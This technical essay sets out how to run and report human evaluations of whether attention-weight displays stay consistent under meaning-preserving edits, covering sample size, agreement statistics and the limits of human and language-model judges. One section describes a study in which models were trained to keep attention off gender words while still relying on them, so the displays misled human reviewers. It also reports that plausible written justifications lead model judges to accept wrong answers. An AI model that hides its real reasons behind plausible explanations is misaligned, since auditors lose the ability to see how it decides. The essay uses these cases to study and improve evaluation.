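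Half of the papers in Mei and colleagues' review also used language models as judges. James notes that such models are often more consistent with themselves than people are, but may repeat systematic errors. A model could help find faulty pairs before the study, but it can't replace human judges, because the aim is to learn what people notice.

Training should use requests that don't appear in the test and include examples of every point on the scale. According to James, novices' ratings vary more at first, and feedback on well-chosen examples makes their ratings more consistent. But if every paraphrase in the training set has a correct rating of 4, the judges will learn to give paraphrases a 4, which is the result the study is supposed to test.

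Payment and time limits can affect the ratings too. James reports that flat fees reward speed and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which may raise agreement for the wrong reason. Hase and Bansal paid by the hour and excluded two participants who did badly on a test of whether they understood the task and one who finished implausibly fast.

Judges shouldn't know the hypothesis, which display came from the original request, or which pairs contain meaning-preserving edits. Researchers can tell them in the instructions that some pairs will look alike and others won't. Hiding the type of edit is harder, because the words reveal it. A judge who sees "fly" in one request and "travel" in the other knows that they mean the same and may expect the shading to match.

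To keep the wording from influencing the ratings, the tester can replace the words with plain boxes and label only the slots, such as "origin" and "destination". The judge can then compare only the shading. For rephrased requests, the tester must first put the matching boxes in the same order, which gives up part of the advantage of using people. Since users will see words rather than boxes, it may be worth showing some pairs both ways, to different judges, to find out how much the wording affects the ratings.

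Each judge should see the pairs in a different random order. Otherwise tiredness or practice could affect judgments of one type of edit more than another. The original display should be on the left for a random half of the pairs.

The colour scale must be the same in every display. If the software draws each display's lowest weight in white and its highest in the darkest shade, three words with weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 will look exactly like three words with weights of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, although the total variation distance is 0.26. The same scaling will shift the dark shading to another word if the first list changes to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, although only 1% of the weight moved. With a fixed scale, white always means 0 and the darkest shade always means the same weight, perhaps 0.5 for short requests. This upper limit should come from pilot data. If the model spreads its attention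 over a hundred tokens, a limit of 0.5 would make every display almost white, and the judges would find them all alike.

### Reference comparisons to mix in

Ratings need reference comparisons just as calculated distances do, so the tester should mix in four kinds of pair:

| Pair | Expected rating | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The same display twice | Almost always 4 | Shows the highest score judges give in practice, and catches careless judges |
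| Original and contrast edit | Low, if the edit should move the attention | Shows whether judges can see a relevant change |
| Two unrelated requests with the same slot types | Low, unless the display is a template | Shows the lowest score to expect |
| A pair the judge has already rated, with the sides swapped | The same as before | Shows how consistent each judge is |

*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), a standard form for documenting human evaluations, lists known good and bad items as a way to check evaluators' work. It has separate questions for agreement between evaluators and for each evaluator's agreement with their own earlier ratings. Such checks are rare. Mei and colleagues found that only 22% of papers described any procedure for ensuring quality, and 6% filtered out poor data.

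Judges should be excluded only for their answers on the identical pairs. Those who say the displays for unrelated requests look alike may be right. If a model highlights the word before the destination in every request, the displays do look the same, and excluding the judges who noticed would hide this pattern.

The reference pairs also provide a scale for interpreting the average rating. Suppose identical pairs average 3.9, meaning-preserving edits 3.6 and unrelated pairs 2.2. The edited pairs are then (3.6 − 2.2) / (3.9 − 2.2) = 82% of the way from unrelated to identical. If unrelated pairs averaged 3.5 instead, the same 3.6 would be only 25% of the way, and the high rating would mostly reflect what all the displays have in common.

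### How many requests

Because edits of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, they count for less than the same number of independent edits. When every request has m edits and the results for two edits of the same request have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent edits that would carry the same information as n edits:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

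With six edits per request and a correlation of 0.5 within each request, 120 edits give as much information as 120 / 3.5, or about 34, independent edits. The correlation is an assumption, and a pilot study could estimate it. If it were 0.2, the 120 edits would be equivalent to 60 independent ones. If it were 1, they would be equivalent to 20, one for each request.

| Design | Edits to judge | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
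|---|---|---|
| 20 requests, 6 edits each | 120 | 34 |
| 20 requests, 12 edits each | 240 | 37 |
| 40 requests, 3 edits each | 120 | 60 |
| 120 requests, 1 edit each | 120 | 120 |

Doubling the number of edits per request hardly increases the effective sample size, which could never exceed 40 with 20 requests. Adding new requests increases it much more than adding edits of the same requests. Several edits of one request are still useful for finding which change moved the attention.

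The true failure rate can be above zero even if a test finds no failures. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is 14% for 20 requests, 5% for 59, and 2.5% for 120.

However, planning for a sample with no failures is risky. If the display fails for 2% of requests, a sample of 59 will contain no failures only about 30% of the time. Otherwise, the study couldn't show that the rate is below 5%, even though it is. A sample of 234 requests can include up to six failures and still keep the upper limit at 5%. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of that size will have six or fewer failures about 80% of the time.

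A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real effect, and 80% is a common minimum. Mei and colleagues found no paper that had used a power calculation to choose its sample size. The medians were 170 items and three evaluators, and reported samples ranged from 10 to 23,040 items.

Comparisons need a calculation of their own, for example to find out whether one model's displays are more consistent than another's. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated power by simulation:

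1. Choose the size of the difference worth detecting, and assume values for how much items and judges vary.
2. Generate artificial ratings from these assumptions for a given number of items and judges.
3. Run the planned statistical test on them.
4. Repeat this many times. The power is the share of runs in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

They took realistic values for variation from several large sets of human ratings. The most common design they found at a 2019 conference had three ratings per item, and most studies used 100 items or fewer. With typical variation, three raters and 100 items gave enough power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.6 points on the four-point scale above. Detecting a difference of 0.05, or 0.15 points, required at least ten ratings per item even when the ratings varied little.

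Forced choice can have the same problem. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer one of two systems. A study with 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a study with 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time. Small studies that do find a significant difference also tend to overestimate its size, because only a large observed difference can reach significance in a small sample.

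The final analysis has to allow for variation in the ratings both between items and between judges. Card and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate the two separately. Hase and Bansal used a simpler method, resampling both participants and items from their data many times and recalculating the result each time.

### Agreement between judges

Suppose two judges compare 120 pairs of displays and call each pair "same" or "different".

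| | Judge B: same | Judge B: different |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: same** | 110 | 4 |
| **Judge A: different** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 112 pairs, so the raw agreement is 93%. But each of them says "same" 95% of the time, and two people who did that without looking would often agree as well. Most agreement statistics therefore subtract an expected level of agreement, Pₑ, from the observed level, Pₒ:

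coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

In Cohen's kappa, Pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random, in the proportions that judge actually used. Both would say "same" for 0.95 × 0.95 of the pairs and "different" for 0.05 × 0.05, so Pₑ is 0.905. Kappa is (0.933 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.30.

Gwet's AC1 uses a different Pₑ. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the general formula. For two labels, it reduces to 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "same". Here Pₑ is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.933 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

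The same ratings thus look mediocre by one measure and excellent by the other. As one label becomes more common, kappa's expected agreement rises towards 1, while AC1's falls towards 0. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that "chance" agreement comes from a model of how people would assign labels if they weren't responding to the items, not from observation. The paper also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated rather than simply repairing kappa.

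Several recent papers treat the low kappa as an artefact. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas as low as 0.000 where one annotator used a single label throughout, and relies on raw agreement and AC1 to show that its annotations are reliable. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes on which its raters agreed for 13 and 14 of 14 models, and says that AC1 correctly reflects the high agreement. (If two raters give all 14 items the same label, kappa is 0 divided by 0, so that 0.00 is a convention and not a result.)

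The low kappa matters for a consistency test because the judges rarely agreed on which pairs were different. At least one judge said "different" for ten pairs, but both did for only two of them. If judge B had pressed "same" every time without looking, while judge A found six pairs different, raw agreement would have risen to 95% and AC1 to 0.95, slightly higher than with an attentive judge B. Kappa would correctly have been 0, because judge B's answers would have contained no information about which pairs differ. AC1 shows that the judges mostly gave the same answers, but not that they agree about failures, which the test is meant to find.

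Calculating agreement separately for each label shows this. For "different", agreement is twice the number of pairs that both judges called different, divided by the number of times the two judges used that label in total, which gives 4/12, or 33%. For "same", it is 220/228, or 96%. Together with the four counts in the table, these figures are more useful than any single coefficient.

The reference pairs help here too, because they make "different" a common answer. Suppose the judges also rate 120 contrast and unrelated pairs. Both say "different" on 104 and "same" on 8, and they disagree on the other 8, with 4 in each direction. Raw agreement over all 240 pairs is still 93%, but kappa and AC1 are now both 0.87. The tester should report the two sets separately, because this result shows that the judges can recognise a different display, but not that they agree about the edited pairs, most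 of which are harder to tell apart.

Kappa is also imprecise when few pairs get the rarer label. In the first example, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.65, even if all 120 pairs are independent. James recommends reporting such intervals and notes that there is no general agreement on the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "fair" or "substantial".

Ratings on a four-point scale need an agreement statistic that treats a 3 and a 4 as closer than a 1 and a 4. Weighted kappa does this for two judges. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of judges and allows missing ratings, which suits a study where each person rates only some of the pairs. Both are sensitive to one rating being much more common than the others, though James classes alpha as less so. Most ratings in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) fell into one category, and the paper reports Gwet's AC2 (the version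 of AC1 for ordered scales) in its main text and weighted kappa in an appendix. Reporting one statistic of each kind shows how much the result depends on the choice.

### A protocol for a slot-filling model

The following design tests whether fewer than 5% of meaning-preserving edits visibly change the attention display for a slot. It uses 240 edited requests, as Gunaratna and colleagues did, but takes each from a different original request.

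1. **Fix the claim and the rules.** A pair fails if at least two of its three judges rate it 1 or 2. The claim holds if the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is below 5%, which allows up to six failures in 240, and if the contrast edits get clearly lower ratings than the meaning-preserving ones. Choose the part of the model, the slot type and the row to display for each request. Register all this publicly before going further.
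2. **Draw the requests.** Take 300 at random, leaving out any that differ from another only in their slot values.
3. **Write the edits without looking at the attention.** Make one meaning-preserving edit to each of 240 requests: 60 new values in the displayed slot, 60 new values in another slot, 60 synonyms and 60 full rephrasings. Make contrast edits to the other 60, and write down where the weight should move.
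4. **Check the edits.** People who won't judge the displays decide whether each edit preserves the meaning. Then run the model and remove meaning-preserving edits that change the predicted label in the displayed row, allowing for the new value where the edit changes it. Replace removed edits with new requests of the same kind, and count the removals.
5. **Prepare the displays.** Use one colour scale throughout, and boxes in place of words. Pair up 120 of the original requests, matched by slot types and length, to make 60 unrelated pairs.
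6. **Recruit and train six judges** who have no connection with the project. Run a small pilot with other people first to test the instructions and the colour scale.
7. **Collect the ratings.** There are 360 pairs, and three judges rate each, which makes 180 pairs per judge. Add 10 identical pairs and 20 repeats for each person. If a comparison takes 20 seconds, 210 comparisons take 70 minutes, which fits into two sessions.
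8. **Analyse by request.** Report the failure rate and its upper limit overall and for each type of edit. With 60 requests per type, only a perfect result puts the limit for that type just below 5%. Compare the average ratings with those of the identical, contrast and unrelated pairs.
9. **Compare the ratings with the calculated distances.** If judges start to see a difference at a total variation distance of about 0.2, later tests of the same model can use that figure and need fewer judges.

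The result applies to an equal mixture of the four types of edit. If users rephrase requests far more often than they change a single verb, the tester should weight each type by how often it occurs. Requests in collections such as ATIS also follow a limited number of patterns, so 240 of them may be less independent than the calculation assumes. Grouping them by pattern when resampling would show whether this affects the result.

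The judging takes about seven person-hours, plus training. Writing and checking the edits will probably take longer. A team limited to 60 requests should keep the reference pairs and test only one type of edit, because a small test with a known floor and ceiling is easier to interpret than a larger one without them.

### What to report

Readers often can't repeat a human evaluation from its published description. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 5% of human evaluations can be repeated from public information. Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 details that make a study reproducible, counting any mention. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20. Most papers stated what they evaluated (98%) and how many items they used (85%), but only about half included the instructions to evaluators, 46% reported agreement and 29% mentioned payment.

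For a consistency test, the report should include:

- the exact question, the scale with its labels, the instructions and a picture of the screen
- the model, the layer, head or slot-type table on display, and any averaging or removal of marker tokens
- the colour scale, including the weight at which it reaches its darkest shade
- how the tester chose the requests, who or what wrote the edits, and how many edits each check removed
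- the number of original requests as well as the number of edits
- how the tester chose the sample size, with the assumed failure rate and correlation
- the number of judges, how the tester found, trained and paid them, and whether they knew the researchers or the hypothesis
- what the judges could see, and how the tester randomised the order and the sides
- the rules for excluding judges or ratings, and how many the tester excluded
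- how many times judges used each rating, for each type of edit and each kind of reference pair
- agreement between judges and of each judge with themselves, with confidence intervals
- how the tester combined ratings when judges disagreed
- every individual rating, with anonymous codes for the judge and the request, together with the displays and the attention weights

Belz and Thomson's form covers most of the general items and can be exported as an appendix. They advise completing it after the design is final and before the experiment starts, as part of a public registration. The tester has to add the items about attention and colour because they are specific to this kind of test.

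It is safest to generate the reported figures directly from the file of ratings. Mei and colleagues offer a model paragraph that describes their own study in the recommended way, but its figures differ from those in their main text. For yes-or-no questions, the model paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54, while the main text gives 81% and 0.51.

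## What annotators' judgements cannot establish

If the judges in such a test almost always choose the top rating, the researchers can report that readers saw little difference between the displays. The ratings alone don't establish that the attention weights hardly changed, that the model reasoned in the same way on both requests, or that the explanation is faithful.

| Claim | What can go wrong |
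|---|---|
| The displays look alike | Judges report this directly, but their reading habits affect the report |
| The weights are numerically close | One shade can stand for a wide range of weights |
| The model reasoned alike | The same weights can average different values, or the output can depend on another part of the model |
| The explanation is faithful | The display can omit the real reason both times |

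Annotators can miss a large change in the weights, and a rank correlation can be low even when almost no weight has moved. If the darkest shade stands for every weight of 0.5 or more, a word looks the same at 0.50 and at 0.80, although 30% of the weight has moved. In a ten-word request, "columbus" might have a weight of 0.55 and the other nine words weights from 0.046 to 0.054. An edit that reverses the order of those nine would move only 2% of the weight, which nobody would see, but Kendall's τ between the two lists would be −0.6.

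*A Song of (Dis)agreement* applies six explanation methods to one film review. The displays look fairly similar, and almost all highlight "technically", but the average τ between them is 0.01. In this case, a judge's impression is a better guide to what a reader would learn from the display than the correlation is.

### How people read highlighted words

A judge's impression also depends on more than the shading. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences with shaded words. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any pattern in the ratings beyond the effect of the shade came from the readers or the text. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate each factor's effect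 while allowing for each person's rating habits.

Shade had by far the largest effect on importance ratings, so people mostly read the display as intended. But they rated longer words as more important than shorter ones with the same shade, up to about eight letters, after which the effect declined. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, and words in long sentences got lower ones. Ratings also rose gradually during the session. One participant gave a full stop shaded red only a 3 because it wasn't clear why a full stop would matter.

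Two further studies tested how general these effects were. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in a fact-checking task. In the other, 60 people rated English reviews shaded with gradient-based scores instead of random ones. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, and sentence length and the drift during the session affected them in two. The effect of sentiment is less certain because it appeared in the first study but not in the one with gradient-based scores, and the German study did not test it.

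The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked the same question about 150 Wikipedia sentences. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP scores, and again found that word length biased the ratings. With random shades, a word such as "York" seemed more important when the word before it in the same phrase, "New", had a darker shade. The paper calls this assimilation. A darker neighbour outside the phrase had the opposite effect, called contrast.

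With SHAP scores, only the following word in the same phrase had a significant effect, and its direction depended on how dark the rated word was. Some results for random shades were close to the usual threshold for significance. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as a proof that such effects exist. It is good evidence that neighbouring words can distort what people see, but it isn't enough to predict the distortion in a particular display.

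Neither group asked people to compare two displays, so the consequences for consistency ratings are an inference. The bias from word length should largely cancel for words that appear in both versions, but it won't for replaced words. When "dayton" replaces "indianapolis", the same shade covers half the width, and a judge may see a difference although the weights are identical. When "boston" replaces "new york", one word replaces two, so a neighbouring word also disappears. New slot values and full rephrasings may therefore be rated too low. Judges' expectations could have the opposite effect, since a judge who thinks the origin city ought to matter may see it as important in both displays, whatever its shade.

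Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study. Bar charts, which show importance separately from the text, removed the effect of word length, but people still judged a word partly by how it ranked against the others in its sentence. Adjusting the colours to offset the predicted biases removed the drift during the session but produced a different length bias.

Replacing the words with plain boxes hides the type of edit from the judges. If all the boxes have the same width, this might also help in the same way as bars, but neither group tested that.

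### When judges agree on the wrong answer

Even people who read the shading perfectly can draw a false conclusion from it. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with models that classify short biographies as those of surgeons or other physicians. Over 80% of the surgeons in the data were men. The researchers strengthened this link between gender and occupation by removing nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that the models would learn to use words such as "she" and "Mr".

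They then added a penalty to the training objective:

−λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the total attention weight on the gender words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when those words have no weight and grows without limit as a approaches 1. In a recurrent network, a λ of just 0.1 cut the gender words' share of the attention from 50.3% to 0.08%. Accuracy stayed at 96.4%, while the same kind of model reached only 93.3% when the gender words were missing, so the penalised model was evidently still using them.

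It could do so because a recurrent network passes information between neighbouring words before it computes attention. The researchers confirmed this on a related task, identifying a person's gender from the pronouns in a biography. When they set the attention on the pronouns to zero after training, the penalised model still got over 99% of the answers right.

Three graduate students who didn't know about the research then looked at attention displays for the occupation task. They saw 50 examples from each of three recurrent models and said, for each example, whether they suspected that gender had influenced the prediction. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

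| Attention shown | Suspected an influence of gender | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Trained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models relied on gender information for their accuracy, which was about the same. The students distrusted the adversary's displays, most of which put nearly all the weight on a single uninformative word. The penalised model's displays still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine", and the students trusted them almost as much as the ordinary ones. Each student gave one trust rating per model, so the gap between the average ratings of 3.00 and 2.67 is a single point in total.

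The students agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.97. The same display misled them all in the same way, so their high agreement is not reassuring here. More judges would not have helped, because the display lacked the information they needed.

Three people is a very small sample, and the wording of the answers makes the result less dramatic than it looks. The negative answer was "No, I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction", which was a fair response when the display showed no such reason. Pruthi and colleagues also did not establish which of the 50 predictions depended on gender, so 66% doesn't measure how often the students were right about the ordinary model.

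*How do I fool you?* (2019) supports the main point with a larger group of 41 domain experts, who considered a model that used race and gender. Those who saw an explanation that mentioned these features were unwilling to trust the model, while those who saw an explanation that omitted them were very likely to trust it.

Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, the penalised model could easily get a perfect score for consistency. If a tester changed "practices medicine" to "works in medicine", the model might even reach its prediction the same way both times, using the gender words that the display left out. Changing "Ms." to "Mr." would reveal more, provided the tester checked the prediction as well as the display.

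### Human expectations as a standard

Annotators may also reject an explanation because it doesn't match how they would have solved the problem. Ju and colleagues argue that this mismatch can't count against the explanation, since models often rely on clues that people would consider unreasonable. Their evidence is a model that kept 64.0% of its answers after they deleted the questions.

That model was BERT, trained on RACE, a collection of multiple-choice questions. With the questions present, it answered 65.7% correctly. Without them, it repeated 68.4% of its correct answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones. So it answered at least 45% of the questions correctly (0.657 × 0.684) without seeing them, whereas guessing among four options would give about 25%.

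Anyone judging an explanation of this model would expect it to highlight the question. For many of the answers, that reassuring explanation might be wrong, and one that ignored the question might be accurate despite looking absurd. The experiment doesn't show exactly how often this happens, because a model can use the question when it is there and still find enough clues to answer without it. A more accurate model might also depend more on the question. But the experiment does show that people's idea of a good reason isn't a reliable standard for judging what this model computed.

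Ju and colleagues object to treating human annotations as the correct answer and scoring explanation methods against them. But they accept that a match with human reasoning can be some evidence that the match came from the model, since many explanation methods use no human annotations.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* comes close to recommending the opposite. It tested the practice, which Jain and Wallace made popular, of judging attention by its rank correlation with other explanation methods. On DistilBERT, the average τ between attention traced through the layers and five other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. But most of the other methods disagreed with each other just as much, so rejecting attention for low agreement would mean rejecting nearly all of them too. Even two versions of SHAP, which are meant to approximate the same quantity, had average correlations of only 0.04 to 0.18.

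The paper therefore advises researchers to stop using rank correlation in this way. It suggests trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the intended use. Its example is a content moderator who is handling an appeal against the removal of a post and has to find the passage that caused the removal. A display that points to a plausible passage saves the moderator time.

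This is sensible advice for a moderator, who can read the highlighted passage and decide whether it breaks the rules, even if the model reacted to something else. It is bad advice for an auditor who wants to know whether the model removes posts for improper reasons, because people would intuitively approve of the displays that Pruthi and colleagues trained their models to produce.

The case against rank correlation also applies only partly to robustness tests. Comparing attention with SHAP assumes that one of them, or some ideal ranking, is right, but a comparison of attention before and after an edit can simply use the original display as its natural reference. The objection that displays can look alike while their full rankings are uncorrelated still applies to robustness tests.

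### What people judge better than formulas

Annotators are most useful for judging whether an edit preserved the meaning, which embedding similarity often gets wrong, and whether a shift in the shading would change what a reader concludes. The distance can be 0.14 whether the weight moved from "fly" to "would" or from the origin to the destination, but only the second shift is likely to mislead someone checking a flight booking.

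People can also notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure. With the ordinary attention display, the students suspected that gender had an influence in two thirds of the examples. A question had prompted them, but they also knew why gender was an improper reason, and an entropy or a correlation does not include that knowledge. Their suspicions could then be tested by changing or removing the gender words.

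Even judgements of meaning vary from person to person, and the variation isn't just carelessness. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained their decisions. Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.31 to 0.41, and one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others. A classifier correctly identified which of the four had written a single annotation 57.3% of the time, and was right 96.4% of the time when given groups of 50 annotations by one person.

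These differences matter when people check edits, because judging a paraphrase involves the same kind of decision. A strict judge will consistently reject edits that a lenient one accepts, so replacing one judge could change which pairs enter the test. The tester should have several people check the edits and see whether leaving out each person's decisions in turn changes the final result.

### Language models as substitute judges

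There is a serious case for using language models as judges, beyond their speed and low cost. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that, on subjective questions, well-prompted models agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. But where people seldom agree, as with the rare failures in a consistency test, a model can meet this standard while seldom agreeing with them.

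The high agreement figures in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) also need a closer look. Four models from OpenAI and Google re-scored 250 responses, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867, and the correlation with human ratings was 0.82. However, the people were rating how appropriate one model's judgements were, so they presumably saw those judgements first and may have deferred to them. The sample also contained equal numbers of responses from each part of the score range, which tends to produce higher correlations than a sample of mostly similar scores. Most displays in a consistency test would be similar.

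Agreement also depends on the question. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), people and models judged explanations of software failures. They agreed well on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a useful action, but the models rated about 90% of the explanations brief enough, while people rated 58% brief enough. People also found brevity the hardest criterion to judge. Judging how alike two displays look is probably more like judging brevity than judging causes, because there is no factual answer to check.

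The most relevant study, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), adapted five published human experiments on explanations, replacing the participants with 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. It tested whether the models would rank different kinds of explanation in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65.

| Study | What the explanation was for | Average correlation |
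|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Interesting someone in a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Helping someone learn to predict outcomes | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Helping someone decide when to follow advice | 0.67 |
| Model improvement | Helping someone correct a model's training data | 0.57 |
| Recourse | Getting a rejected loan applicant to act | 0.51 |

These averages are hard to interpret. The studies of teaching, reliance and model improvement each ranked only three conditions, and half of all random orders of three items have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the correct one. The exact matches are better evidence, since the models reproduced the human order in 18 of 42 attempts and random ordering would do so in about 7. The recourse figure instead measures how strongly a model's willingness to follow a plan falls as the plan's cost rises. People showed only a moderate relationship, so a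 model with a higher score may be less like them.

The models' worst results are relevant to attention displays. Two of the Claude models ranked the conditions of the model-improvement study in nearly the reverse order. On a text classification task, the models were already so accurate without help that explanations could improve little, and Kenny and colleagues moved that result to an appendix. Kenny and colleagues also gave the models importance scores as written numbers. A model that reads numbers has no coloured area to misjudge, so it can't reproduce the effect of word length. If the weights are available as numbers, a distance measure can compare them exactly with very little computation.

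Kenny and colleagues present their method as a complement to user studies, which seems right. *ConSim* (2025) used models as simulated users of another kind of explanation, and similarly describes the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study.

Model judges also have biases, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several, including a preference for answers in a certain position and for the majority's opinion. It also notes that studies of the reasons these judges give have checked whether the reasons are coherent or stable, but not whether they are faithful. Trusting a model judge because its reasons sound sensible would therefore repeat the mistake people make with attention displays.

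Plausible explanations can mislead model judges too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when these were shown alone, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with a plain written justification. Step-by-step reasoning had a slightly larger effect than the plain justification, and deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect.

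The models also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. They had become more likely to accept any answer, without becoming clearly better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The two changes partly cancelled, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Generic text with no support for the answer did not have this effect, so the content of the justification seems to matter. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead accepted fewer wrong answers. The remedies Cai and colleagues tried, such as warning the judge or having it solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied between models.

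The effect may differ in size for attention displays, which aren't written arguments. But a model judge asked whether the highlighted words are the real reason for a label could be misled in a similar way, and it has no more access than a person to what the other model computed. For a consistency test, it is safer to show the model judge only the two displays and the rating scale, without any account of why the highlighted words should matter.

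A panel of model judges may also be less varied than it seems. Chen and colleagues tried to make small models imitate individual annotators by showing them 50 of the annotator's earlier annotations, a written profile of the annotator, or both. The imitations were limited and unstable. Further training on the annotator's work was much more effective, but it requires hundreds of annotations from the person being replaced. Larger models narrowed the gap on some measures but were not consistently better imitators.

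*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with GPT-4o, a much older model. It found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept GPT-4o from simulating the participants accurately. Asking one model to play six judges is therefore not a substitute for recruiting six people.

A tester who still wants to use a model for most of the ratings should first compare its ratings with people's on pairs from the same study, including enough visible failures to measure agreement on them separately. The tester should give the model the displays as images, as readers will see them. If the model identifies the same failures as the human judges, the tester can reasonably use it to extend the test to more requests, but its ratings still describe only how the displays look.
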